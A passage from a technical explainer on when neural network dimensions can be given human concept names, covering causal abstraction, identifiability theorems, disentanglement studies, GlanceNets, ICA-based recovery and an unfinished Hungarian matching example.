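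Identifiability theorems have the same limitation. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) treats recovery of individual factors as the special case of block recovery in which every block has one member. A theorem that guarantees block recovery therefore supports names for blocks, and for single factors only where a block has one member.

### Heated metal

So far, turning one knob has not turned another. But in a hot steel bar, temperature causes colour. The bar glows dull red at about 700 °C and closer to yellow at about 1,100 °C, so turning the temperature knob also turns the colour knob.

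People know that a heated metal's temperature affects its colour, and the article treats this link as part of what the words mean. It argues that someone who understands heated metal would not call a dimension "temperature" unless it affected the colour dimension in a similar way.

In the article's example, a network has three dimensions. M₁ holds the temperature in Celsius, M₃ holds it in Fahrenheit, and M₂ holds the colour. To put numbers on it, let M₂ be the hue in degrees around a colour wheel, with red at 0 and yellow at 60. We start with a bar at 700 °C:

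| Intervention on the bar | M₁ (°C) | M₃ (°F) | M₂ (hue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 1,292 | 0 |
| Heat it to 1,100 °C | 1,100 | 2,012 | 60 |
| Make it yellow without heating it | 700 | 1,292 | 60 |
| Heat it to 1,100 °C but keep it red | 1,100 | 2,012 | 0 |

The second row could easily mislead a player, because heating the bar changes M₂, as it would if M₂ were a blend of temperature and colour. The last row rules out a blend, because M₂ does not respond to heat when we force the colour to stay red, perhaps by editing the picture. When factors are causally linked, a player sometimes has to hold one fixed while changing another.

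Proposition 4 generalises the table. In a block-aligned representation, each block of dimensions corresponds to a group of factors. If we force those factors to chosen values, interventions on other factors no longer affect the block. Forcing them to different values changes the block's average readings.

The first part follows from the rule against mixing. Once we fix a block's own factors, only noise remains in its formula, so temperature can affect M₂ only through colour. The second part restates invertibility. Neither part requires the factors to be causally independent, so block alignment still makes sense for heated metal. We could also put temperature and colour into one block, but we would then lose their separate names.

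The article concludes that block alignment is enough for name transfer even when factors cause one another, as long as the player doesn't change too many factors at once.

However, the table does not show that M₁ influences M₂. When the bar gets hotter, its colour changes, and the network reads both properties from the new picture. Proposition 4 is about changes to the bar, so it does not predict what would happen to M₂ if someone raised M₁ directly inside the network.

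### Two routes to the same answer

A person might want to raise M₁ by hand, for example to see what the network would predict for a hotter bar without having a picture of one. For the prediction to make sense, the network's dimensions should affect each other in the same way that the person's concepts do.

The article states this as a condition on two *structural causal models*. Such a model lists some variables and gives a rule for computing each one from its direct causes. One model describes the person's concepts H, the other describes the dimensions M, and a block-aligned map β translates from H to M. The dimensions form an *aligned causal abstraction* of the concepts if, for every intervention on H, both routes through this diagram lead to the same place:

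$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
do(H_I \leftarrow h_I) & \xrightarrow{\ \text{person's model}\ } & p\big(H \mid do(H_I \leftarrow h_I)\big) \\[4pt]
\big\downarrow{\scriptstyle\beta} & & \big\downarrow{\scriptstyle\beta_*} \\[4pt]
do(M_J \leftarrow m_J) & \xrightarrow{\ \text{network's model}\ } & p\big(M \mid do(M_J \leftarrow m_J)\big)
\end{array}
$$

On the route that goes right and then down, the person imagines the intervention, works out its consequences, and translates the result into readings (β\* applies β to every possible outcome). On the route that goes down and then right, we translate the intervention first and then use the network's model to compute the consequences. A diagram *commutes* if its routes always give the same result.

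The article then gives a case where the two routes give different results. Every dimension is aligned with its concept, but the network's model has no arrow from temperature to colour. Suppose we start from the red bar again and set the temperature to 1,100 °C. On the first route, the person infers that the bar turns yellow, which translates to M₁ = 1,100 and M₂ = 60. On the second, we set M₁ to 1,100, but M₂ stays at 0 because nothing connects it to M₁, so the network represents a bar at 1,100 °C that is still dull red.

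Concept-based models typically compute all their dimensions in parallel from the input, so editing one should leave the others unchanged. For example, someone who corrects the temperature reading would have to correct the colour reading separately.

The article says that block alignment is sufficient for name transfer, but a few paragraphs later it says that alignment is not sufficient if the two causal models are very different. These statements seem to conflict, but they can both be true if they refer to different games. In the original game, the player changes the world and watches the display, and alignment is enough. In the extended game, the player also changes the readings and expects the consequences to follow, which requires the commuting diagram as well as alignment.

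It is also not obvious where the network's causal model should come from. According to the article, causal discovery, a family of methods that infer causal graphs from data, can recover it in practice. But the readings for temperature and colour are correlated because hot bars are yellow. Given only the readings, a discovery method could add an arrow from M₁ to M₂ that doesn't exist in the network's computation, and the diagram would then appear to commute. Intervening on the network itself would be safer.

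### When the translation can be anything

Most interpretability research uses causal abstraction in the opposite direction, with the network as the detailed system and a simple algorithm as the abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

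Here 𝓛 is the detailed system and 𝓗 is the algorithm. The map ω translates an intervention i on the system into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the resulting states. Running the system under i and then translating its state with τ must give the same result as running the algorithm under ω(i).

In their worked example, one variable has to be matched to a block of neurons. A small hand-built network receives four inputs, and two of its neurons compare the first two, x₁ and x₂. One neuron holds the positive part of x₁ − x₂ and the other the positive part of x₂ − x₁. In the algorithm, a single variable records whether x₁ and x₂ are equal. Neither neuron can be named "equal" on its own, because the first is also 0 when x₂ is larger and the second is also 0 when x₁ is larger. The name can apply to the pair, because x₁ and x₂ are equal exactly when the two neurons have the same value.

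The condition alone does not make an explanation understandable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful". The translation can also be incomprehensible. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* notes that earlier definitions of causal abstraction do not require the translation to be simulatable, so its own version requires block alignment.

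A more basic problem is that an unrestricted translation can make almost anything match. Philosophers have worried about this for decades. Geiger and colleagues recount that, in early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the system's states to the computation's states. A series of "triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that they needed stricter criteria.

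Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a version of this worry holds for neural networks. (They are not the Suter and colleagues who introduced PIDA.) Their tests use an invertible function φ to rewrite a layer's activations as new variables. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the value of one new variable from the second run into the first, converts the result back into activations, and lets the network finish. If the output always matches what a given algorithm would produce after the corresponding change to its own variables, that algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

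Their theorem is that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can produce every output from some setting of its activations, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Roughly, each input then produces a unique pattern of activations, and φ can act as a lookup table that maps every swapped pattern to activations that give the desired answer. This lookup table is invertible, so requiring φ to be invertible does not rule it out.

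Unlike the theorem, the experiments include networks that cannot do the task. One task is to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that the vectors are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With a sufficiently complex φ, a randomly initialised network gave the algorithm's answer after more than 80 per cent of swaps. In another task, a language model completes sentences in which one named person gives something to another. The algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size, although only the two larger ones learn the task even after full training. Restricting φ to linear maps gave more believable results on the largest model, with the match improving roughly as the model learned the task.

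One check did expose the lookup tables: the match collapsed when Sutter and colleagues trained φ on some people's names and tested it on others. The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also think that the question of which translations to allow is best studied alongside generalisation and prediction. For name transfer, this suggests testing a proposed name on cases not used to find it.

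Linear maps are not entirely safe either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English language model with one extra neuron in some layer. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1), but has no outgoing connections and so affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer, n, determines whether the model writes "is" (when n is negative) or "are" (when n is positive).

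Now we define a new variable halfway between the two, u = (g + n)/√2, where g is the useless neuron. If n is −0.5 for any singular subject, "the man" gives (g, n) = (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5). When we copy u from the second sentence into the first, keep the perpendicular variable (n − g)/√2 unchanged, and convert back, we get (0, 0.5). The sentence about the man now gets "are", as if the model had a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Copying u in the other direction gives "is", which fits the same false rule.

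In this example, running the model on "the woman" would raise suspicion, since it still writes "is". But Sutter and colleagues report finding such false features in trained language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient. However, their account relies on the two directions being "causally independent" in the model, which they admit is hard to define.

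The rule against mixing would detect the problem in the imaginary case. If we hold the subject's gender fixed and change "the woman" to "the women", both n and u change. So u depends on number as well as gender and can't be named after either. The swaps didn't reveal this because every subject in them was singular. But the rule detects the problem only if gender and number are in separate blocks, because a single block for "grammatical features of the subject" would allow u to mix them.

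## Learning a representation that can be matched to factors

So far, the team has had to find out whether the dimensions of an existing network could be named. They could instead try to train a network whose dimensions can be named. Training on unlabelled images would take the least effort, but without further assumptions it cannot be relied on to separate size from hue, even if the images were unlimited and the training perfect.

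### The rotation problem

Suppose that size s and hue h, each measured from its average, are independent and follow standard Gaussian distributions (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1). One network stores them separately, as (s, h). Another rotates them by 45 degrees:

$$M_1 = \frac{s + h}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad M_2 = \frac{h - s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new dimensions each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so M₁ and M₂ are independent standard Gaussians with the same joint distribution as size and hue.

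Their meanings differ, though. A sprite one unit larger than average, with average hue, gives (0.71, −0.71), while a sprite of average size that is one unit bluer gives (0.71, 0.71). M₁ is the same for both, so it can't be called "size" or "hue", and neither can M₂.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) applies this argument to the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), on which most methods in this area build. A VAE has an *encoder*, which turns an image into a mean and a variance for each dimension, and a *decoder*, which rebuilds the image from values sampled from the distributions these define. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises representations that differ from a fixed distribution called the *prior*, usually independent standard Gaussians. The rotated representation fits this prior as well as the separate one does. The decoder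 can also undo the rotation and rebuild the image just as accurately, so the training objective does not favour (s, h).

The rotation is a problem partly because the factors are Gaussian. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe it as an old problem in statistics, with a known solution when the factors are non-Gaussian and mix linearly. If size and hue are spread evenly over a square, rotating the square by 45 degrees produces a diamond. Near the diamond's right-hand corner, M₁ is high and M₂ must be close to 0, so the two are no longer independent. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this dependence by looking for the linear combinations that are as independent as possible. It can recover the factors up to order, sign and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian.

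The clue disappears when the mixing can be nonlinear. For example, we can replace each person's foot length with its percentile among people of the same height. That percentile is independent of height, and the two together determine the original foot length. We could equally keep foot length and replace height with its percentile among people with the same foot length. Both descriptions consist of independent variables and preserve all the original information. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) shows that if the mixing functions are unrestricted, there are always infinitely many such solutions.

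In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a version for disentanglement. For any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the factors' joint distribution while making every new dimension depend on every factor almost everywhere. Any collection of images that fits the separate factors therefore fits the mixed ones equally well.

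We can build one of these maps for evenly spread factors by converting them to Gaussians, rotating, and converting back. For example, a sprite at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for hue converts to (1, 0). A 45-degree rotation moves it to (0.71, −0.71), which converts back to the 76th and 24th percentiles. A sprite at the 50th percentile for size and the 84th for hue ends up at the 76th percentile on both new dimensions. The new dimensions are evenly spread and independent, like the old ones, but each depends on both size and hue.

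Discrete factors have the same problem, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose half the sprites are hearts and, independently, half have an outline. A dimension that is 1 when a sprite is a heart or has an outline, but not both, is also 1 half the time, and it is independent of whether the sprite is a heart. A network that stores this dimension and one for "heart" therefore has two independent dimensions, but the first can't take the name of either factor.

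Locatello and colleagues say that real images may have some structure that a learner could exploit, but that someone has to build the right preference into the method and the data have to match it.

### Twelve thousand models

To find out whether popular methods already had suitable built-in biases, Locatello and colleagues tested six variants of the VAE, each with an extra penalty meant to encourage separate dimensions. They ran every method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven image sets, for a total of 12,600 training runs. Four of the image sets already existed, including dSprites, and three were versions of dSprites with random colours, noise or patches of a painting added. Every model had the same architecture and a ten-dimensional representation.

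The researchers then tried to predict each model's disentanglement score from its settings. The method explained 37 per cent of the variation on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. The seed had enough effect that a good run with poor settings often scored higher than a bad run with good settings.

That would matter less if a team could recognise the good runs. However, all six scores in the study need labelled factors or access to the program that generated the images, and measures that need neither, such as rebuilding error, were of little help. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing settings by their score in one place and using them in another. They compared each resulting model with one picked at random and recorded how often it did at least as well:

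| | Same image set | A random image set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| A random score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A useless rule would get about 50 per cent, so 80.7 per cent is respectable. However, reaching it requires labels for the images the team wants to explain. A team that tuned its method on sprites and then moved to unlabelled images would get results closer to those in the right-hand column.

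Most of the penalties discourage correlations between the randomly drawn values that the decoder receives, and those correlations generally fell as the penalty grew. But correlations between the encoder's means generally rose, except with one method that penalises them directly. This matters for explanations because researchers usually take the means as the representation.

These experiments cover one architecture, a preset range of penalties and methods published before 2019, so they can't rule out a better unsupervised method. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the scores do not always identify the same models as disentangled. In practice, a team that wants to name dimensions needs some labels, some other information about how the images were generated, or an assumption it can defend.

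### Groups with different statistics

One kind of extra information is a second variable, observed alongside each image, that affects how the factors vary. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) calls this an *auxiliary variable* and gives the time index of a recording as an example. The variable doesn't have to name any factor. In the earlier example, it could be a record of which illustrator drew each sprite, since each illustrator chose shape and size independently, but how often they chose each shape and size differed between illustrators.

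For example, suppose that size and hue are independent Gaussians within each illustrator's work, and that for one illustrator size has variance 4 and hue has variance 1. In the rotated representation, each dimension has variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so the two dimensions have a correlation of −0.6. A learner required to make the dimensions independent within every group would therefore rule out the rotation and keep (s, h).

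This doesn't work if the illustrators differ only in their averages. Suppose one draws sprites that are two units larger on average, with both variances still equal to 1. The rotated dimensions then have averages of 1.41 and −1.41, but they remain independent within the group, so the learner can't rule them out. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, in general, no amount of data removes the mixing if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change from group to group.

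Their main theorem requires the factors to be continuous and independent given the auxiliary variable u, with distributions from a broad class called exponential families. The function from factors to images must never send two settings to the same image (apart from added noise). There must also be enough different groups. With n factors and k changing parameters for each, the theorem needs at least

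$$nk + 1$$

values of u, and the groups must differ in sufficiently varied ways. Two Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change need 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 groups.

Under these conditions, two models that fit the data equally well agree up to a linear transformation of certain summaries of the factors. For a Gaussian factor z with a changing mean and variance, the summaries are z and z². The linear transformation could still mix different factors, but a further theorem rules out this mixing if each factor has at least two changing parameters and the functions involved are smooth enough. The models' factors can then differ only by a reordering and a separate continuous function for each factor, so the representation is aligned if the factors vary over intervals.

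Khemakhem and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with up to five hidden sources. They divided the data into 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, used the segment number as u, and mixed the sources with a neural network. With five sources, the average correlation between each of their model's dimensions and its best-matching source was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants that penalise mixing did much worse.

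The experiments use data chosen to satisfy the theorem, so they mainly confirm that training can find the solution when one exists. After publication, the paper was revised to withdraw a claim that the proof covers discrete observations, because of an error, though it reports experiments suggesting that recovery is possible there too. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither this theorem nor the earlier work on auxiliary variables gives practitioners guidance on how many samples they need.

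### Pairs, labels and interventions

An auxiliary variable changes the distribution of the factors, while other kinds of information constrain particular images more directly. The rotation example shows what each of these other kinds adds.

Suppose someone supplies pairs of sprites that have the same size but independently chosen hues, without telling us what the size is. Between the two sprites in a pair, the first dimension of the separate representation stays the same, while both dimensions of the rotated one change. A learner that looks for a dimension that is constant within every pair will reject the rotation. This requires the shared factor to actually be constant. If the person who made the pairs matched sizes by eye and tended to misjudge blue sprites, the learner would learn the same error.

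Pairs that share only one factor may be enough to identify only that factor. If the two sprites share a size but differ in both horizontal and vertical position, a learner could rotate the position coordinates without affecting the size dimension. The team could then label one dimension "size" and a block of dimensions "position", as in block alignment, but would need other pairs to separate the two coordinates. The same applies to larger groups of images that share a factor.

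Labels for a few images are even more direct. For a sprite with s = 1 and h = 0, the labels match the separate representation and contradict the rotated one, which gives (0.71, −0.71). If a rotation were the only possible error, one or two accurate labels would be enough. Neural networks can learn far more complicated maps, so in practice the labels have to cover the range of each factor and its combinations with the others. The two illustrators would also cause a problem here, because if every labelled heart is large, a dimension that detects hearts can fit the size labels perfectly.

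Interventions provide another kind of contrast. Suppose we have the original sprites, a second collection in which someone increased only the sizes, and a third in which they changed only the hues. Increasing size by two units changes one average in the separate representation but both averages in the rotated one. The same change in the mean didn't help in the previous section, but it helps here because we know that only one factor changed in each collection, so we can require that only one dimension change in the representation.

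That demand would be wrong for heated metal, because heating the bar also changes its colour. The learner would need to know this causal link or have enough interventions to infer it. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) treats interventions as a form of supervision. This seems right even when nobody has labelled any factor values, because someone still has to know what they changed and what they left alone.

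### How GlanceNets learn names

*GlanceNets* use labels for some of the factors. Marconato and colleagues designed them as concept-based models, so the models have to predict a class as well as learn a representation. They begin with an ordinary VAE encoder.

The dimensions fall into two groups. The interpretable ones, M_J, are meant to match factors that people understand. The *opaque* ones hold whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the image, such as background texture. The decoder receives both groups, but the classifier computes its weighted sums from M_J alone.

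The prior is different from that of an ordinary VAE. Each class y has its own Gaussian distribution over the representation, and the centre of that distribution serves as a *prototype* for the class. During training, the model pulls the representation of each image towards the distribution for its class. (At test time, GlanceNets also use the prototypes to reject unfamiliar inputs, as a defence against concept leakage.)

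For an image x of class y, the model tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q(m \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid m) + \log p(y \mid m_J)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid x)\,\|\,p(m \mid y)\big)$$

Here q is the encoder's distribution. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards correct class prediction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from the prior for class y, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

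None of these terms mentions size or hue. On images with factor labels g, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the model therefore pays a further penalty:

$$\Omega(m, g) = -\sum_k \big[g_k \log \sigma(m_k) + (1 - g_k)\log(1 - \sigma(m_k))\big]$$

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The full objective is the average of 𝓛 minus γ times the average of Ω, where γ sets the weight of the factor labels. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would reward the model for getting the labels wrong.)

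Suppose a sprite's size label is 0.8. The size penalty is smallest when σ(m) = 0.8, at m = 1.39, where it equals 0.50. A reading of −1.39 would make σ(m) = 0.2 and give a penalty of 1.33. In general, the best reading for a label g is log(g/(1 − g)), which rises with the factor and does not depend on any other factor. If the network reached this minimum on every possible image, each labelled factor would satisfy both D1 and D2, and the team would know in advance which dimension was "size".

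The prior, another part of the objective, draws the readings towards their class prototype, but a sprite's class may depend on its position as well as its size. Two sprites of equal size in different classes could then get slightly different size readings, which would violate D1. The strength of this effect depends on the weights β and γ. Marconato and colleagues got the best alignment with β at about 1, the ordinary VAE value, which they attribute to the factor labels making a stronger penalty unnecessary.

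In their experiments, the class does not meet the conditions for an auxiliary variable that provides a guarantee of its own, so matching the representation to the factors depends mostly on the factor labels. On dSprites, a linear rule over the continuous factors divides the images into two classes. If the rule were "size plus horizontal position is above some threshold", small sprites in the positive class would have to be far to the right. Size and position would then be dependent within the class even though they are independent overall. Two classes are also too few for the theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues, which would need at least eight for this model's seven dimensions.

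### The alignment experiment

Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models, which also predict from labelled concepts but have no decoder or class prototypes. Both used the same encoder design and number of dimensions. The researchers provided factor labels for 1 to 100 per cent of the training images. They measured alignment with a score based on how well a linear model could predict the factors while relying on a different dimension for each.

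The three image sets make very different demands:

| Image set | Content | Dimensions | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | White shapes on a black background | 7 | 2 |
| MPI3D | Rendered objects held by a robot arm | 21 | 10 |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces | 10 | 4 |

GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of the 15 combinations of image set and amount of labelling. The gap reached 15 percentage points on dSprites and was at least 8 points on MPI3D. On CelebA with every image labelled, it was almost 8 points. Class accuracy was comparable in 14 of the 15 cases, so better alignment did not generally make predictions less accurate.

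With labels on 1 per cent of the images, both kinds of model reached very high alignment on the synthetic images of dSprites and MPI3D but did much worse on the faces in CelebA. On CelebA, GlanceNets did slightly worse than the bottleneck models at 10 per cent and better only from 25 per cent upwards.

Part of the reason is that 1 per cent is a much larger sample of dSprites than of CelebA. One per cent of the dSprites training set is about 5,900 labelled images, drawn from a dataset in which five factors vary and every combination of them occurs. The CelebA set had about 127,000 photographs, so 1 per cent is at most about 1,300, and the faces differ in many unlabelled ways. The CelebA attributes are also correlated. The ten used included "male", "bald" and "no beard", and a small sample will contain few bald women to show that baldness and sex can vary separately.

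Marconato and colleagues kept only the ten of CelebA's 40 attributes that concept bottleneck models fit well, which made the task easier. That choice is unlikely to have favoured GlanceNets over their rivals, but it makes the result for faces optimistic.

Another limitation is that the experiment had no opaque dimensions, because the number of dimensions equalled the number of labelled factors (counting each shape and each colour as a separate factor). On dSprites, this hardly matters, since the labelled factors determine the whole picture. On CelebA, the decoder had to reconstruct a face from ten numbers with names like "smiling" and "wearing hat". It could do better if "wearing hat" also carried some information about the background, which would violate D1. Reconstruction had a low weight on CelebA, which should make this less likely, but the experiment does not test whether opaque dimensions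 would keep such information out of the named ones. It also compares complete systems, so it can't separate the benefit of the decoder from that of the class prototypes.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

Researchers have returned to unsupervised methods with more explicit assumptions. Nelson and colleagues start by distinguishing two kinds of identifiability that earlier work often blurred together. A representation is *statistically identifiable* if separate training runs produce the same one, and *structurally identifiable* if it matches the factors that generated the data, in both cases up to some simple change.

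Agreement between runs is therefore a weaker property than matching the factors. If every run produced the pair (0.6s + 0.4h, 0.4s + 0.6h), the representation would be perfectly stable, but neither dimension could be named "size" because each mixes s and h. Finding the same dimension 3 every time a network is retrained doesn't show that the dimension matches a human-interpretable factor.

Real networks never agree exactly, so Nelson and colleagues allow an error of ε. Let f and f′ be the encoders from two runs, u the function that gives the true factors for an input, and t a change from an agreed set, such as rotations. The two conditions are

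$$\text{statistical: } \lVert f - t \circ f' \rVert \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{structural: } \lVert t \circ f - u \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The double bars stand for the largest difference over practically all inputs, so the bound limits the error on individual inputs, not just the average. If t can only reorder dimensions and flip signs, we can use the structural condition to judge how far to trust a name. A size reading is within ε of the true size. The readings for two sprites of the same size can differ by up to 2ε because of their hues, so D1 holds only approximately. The readings put two sprites in the right order whenever their true sizes differ by more than 2ε.

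Their first theorem concerns agreement between runs. It assumes that the runs end with the same outputs, and that the decoder (or whatever part of the network follows the representation) doesn't stretch or shrink small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. The representations then agree up to a *rigid* change, meaning a rotation, reflection or shift, with

$$\varepsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta$$

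where c_D and Δ do not depend on the model. With no distortion, ε is 0. But the square root makes small distortions expensive: at L = 0.01, it is already 0.14, and at L = 0.1, it is 0.46.

The dimensions can't be named while the representation is known only up to a rotation, so the next step is to apply ICA to the trained representation. The method trains an ordinary autoencoder, which has an encoder and a decoder but no prior. It then rescales the representation so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance (*whitening*), and uses ICA to find the rotation that makes the dimensions as independent as possible. A second theorem shows that this leaves only the order and signs of the dimensions undetermined, with a somewhat different tolerance.

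A third theorem extends the result from stability to recovering the true factors. It additionally requires that the factors be independent and non-Gaussian, that the process that turns them into images also limit its stretching and shrinking, and that the autoencoder reconstruct its inputs perfectly.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the new assumptions exclude its counterexamples. ICA can detect a plain rotation when the factors are non-Gaussian. The curved map for evenly spread factors stretches distances so much that a tight enough limit on distortion rules it out. For instance, at average size and the 99th percentile of hue, a small change in hue moves the mixed representation almost four times as far.

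It is harder to say whether real images meet such a limit. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square moving sideways on a black background. If the square is 10 pixels tall, moving it one pixel turns 10 pixels white and 10 black, wherever it starts. Equal movements therefore cause equal changes in the image, which is ideal. But the same movement changes 40 pixels if the square is 20 pixels tall, so the distances are no longer uniform once size varies too. Their extension to this case allows squares of any size above zero, but moving a vanishingly small square changes almost nothing, so the sizes seem to need a lower limit as well. They say the distortion conditions are difficult to test in practice and call this their main limitation.

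### How well the recipe works

Nelson and colleagues first tested stability by trying to match the representations from two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The best reordering of dimensions left an average difference of 0.219 times the representation's diameter. The best rigid transformation, found by comparing the two runs directly, reduced this to 0.150. ICA, which works without that comparison, reached 0.202, about a quarter of the possible improvement. For image models that learn by filling in hidden patches, it achieved nearly 60 per cent. ICA therefore makes separate runs more alike, but a name for dimension 3 in one run of Pythia would still be a poor guide to any single dimension in the other.

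They then tested whether ICA recovers known factors. The table gives *modularity*, a score that is higher when each dimension carries information about only one factor, with a maximum of 1:

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Average of four image sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Best of three specialised methods | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

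On Shapes3D, a simple synthetic dataset, the gain from ICA is large. On the version of MPI3D that has photographs of a real robot instead of rendered images, the gain almost vanishes, and all three specialised methods score at least slightly higher. Even the best average score is well below 1, so many dimensions still mix factors.

The training used no factor labels, but the researchers used labels to find each method's best setting and show the most it could achieve. Locatello and colleagues had identified this choice of setting as the step that fails without labels. The recipe has only one setting to tune, which should help, but a team without labels should expect somewhat worse results.

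### From drawn images to real ones

Evidence from real images has grown slowly, partly because few datasets record the factors that produced each image. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA* (2020) reported 22 meaningful variables in EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. EMNIST labels the character in each image but not its slant or line thickness, so there was no list of true factors to compare the variables with.

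Nelson and colleagues instead chose a practical test, detecting whether cells changed after a gene was switched off. Biologists look for these changes in photographs, but the images also vary between laboratories, microscopes and plates (the trays that hold the cells), and a classifier can easily mistake these differences for biological changes. The researchers applied whitening and ICA to OpenPhenom, a large model trained on such images, and trained classifiers to tell altered cells from untouched ones. They tested the classifiers on plates not used to train them.

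For cells with an altered MTOR gene, the unmodified representation scored 0.663, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whitening raised the score to 0.690, and ICA raised it to 0.705. A random rotation after whitening gave 0.679, so the directions that ICA found seem to matter. The pattern was similar for the other five genes, although ICA's gain over whitening was only 0.004 for PLK1.

The useful information also became more concentrated in a small share of the dimensions. This fits the idea that ICA separates biological effects from differences between plates, and the setting is more demanding than sprites. But the evidence is still indirect, because nobody had a list of the true factors, the model surely doesn't rebuild its images perfectly, and a better score on new plates doesn't show what any one dimension means.

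### What each route requires

The routes differ in who has to supply the missing information, and in what goes wrong if it is inaccurate:

| Route | Information needed | Main assumptions | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable | A group or time label for every example | Factors are independent within groups, and enough groups differ in more than their averages | Each factor, up to its own function |
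| Pairs or groups | Which examples share a factor | The shared factor is constant and the others vary | The shared factor, with the rest possibly left as a block |
| A few factor labels | Factor values for some examples | The labels are accurate and cover enough combinations | The labelled factors and their names |
| Known interventions | What changed in each collection | Nothing else changed, apart from known effects | The factors that someone intervened on |
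| Limited distortion and ICA | No labels for training, though the experiments used them to choose settings | Factors are independent and non-Gaussian, distortion is low, and rebuilding is perfect | All factors up to order and sign, within a tolerance |

A team with a modest budget and a short list of names would probably do best to label some images, seeking out rare combinations such as small hearts or bald women. Group labels and pairs are attractive when the data already includes them, as with recordings over time or several photographs of one object. The assumptions behind the ICA recipe are the hardest to check, but trying it on an existing network takes little effort.

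Factor labels are also the only method here that always names the dimensions during training. With an auxiliary variable or ICA, even if the method succeeds completely, the team gets separate dimensions in an unknown order and still has to work out which one represents size.

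## Matching dimensions to names and scoring the match

A team with a trained network and a list of names still has to decide which name, if any, goes with each dimension. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes a procedure that starts from annotated inputs. In practice, the team builds a table with a row for each dimension and a column for each factor, fills it with a measure of association, and uses it to assign the names. It then scores the result, ideally with one score for mixing (D1) and another for how simply each dimension follows its factor (D2).

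### From a table to names

Here is an invented table for a set of coloured sprites. Each entry is the absolute correlation between a dimension and a factor, because a dimension whose value falls as sprites grow can still take the name "size".

| | Size | Hue | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| M₂ | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| M₃ | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Taking the largest entries first works badly here. M₁ gets "horizontal position" (0.80) and M₂ gets "size" (0.75), which leaves M₃ with "hue" (0.10), for a total correlation of 1.65. Giving "size" to M₃ and "hue" to M₂ raises the total to 2.15.

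*Hungarian matching* is a standard algorithm for finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. It starts from shortfalls, which here are the differences between each entry and 0.80, the largest. In hundredths, the steps are:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}65&55&0\\5&15&70\\10&70&60\end{pmatrix}
\;\to\;
\begin{pmatrix}65&55&0\\0&10&65\\0&60&50\end{pmatrix}
\;\to\;
\begin{pmatrix}65&45&0\\0&0&65\\0&50&50\end{pmatrix}
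$$

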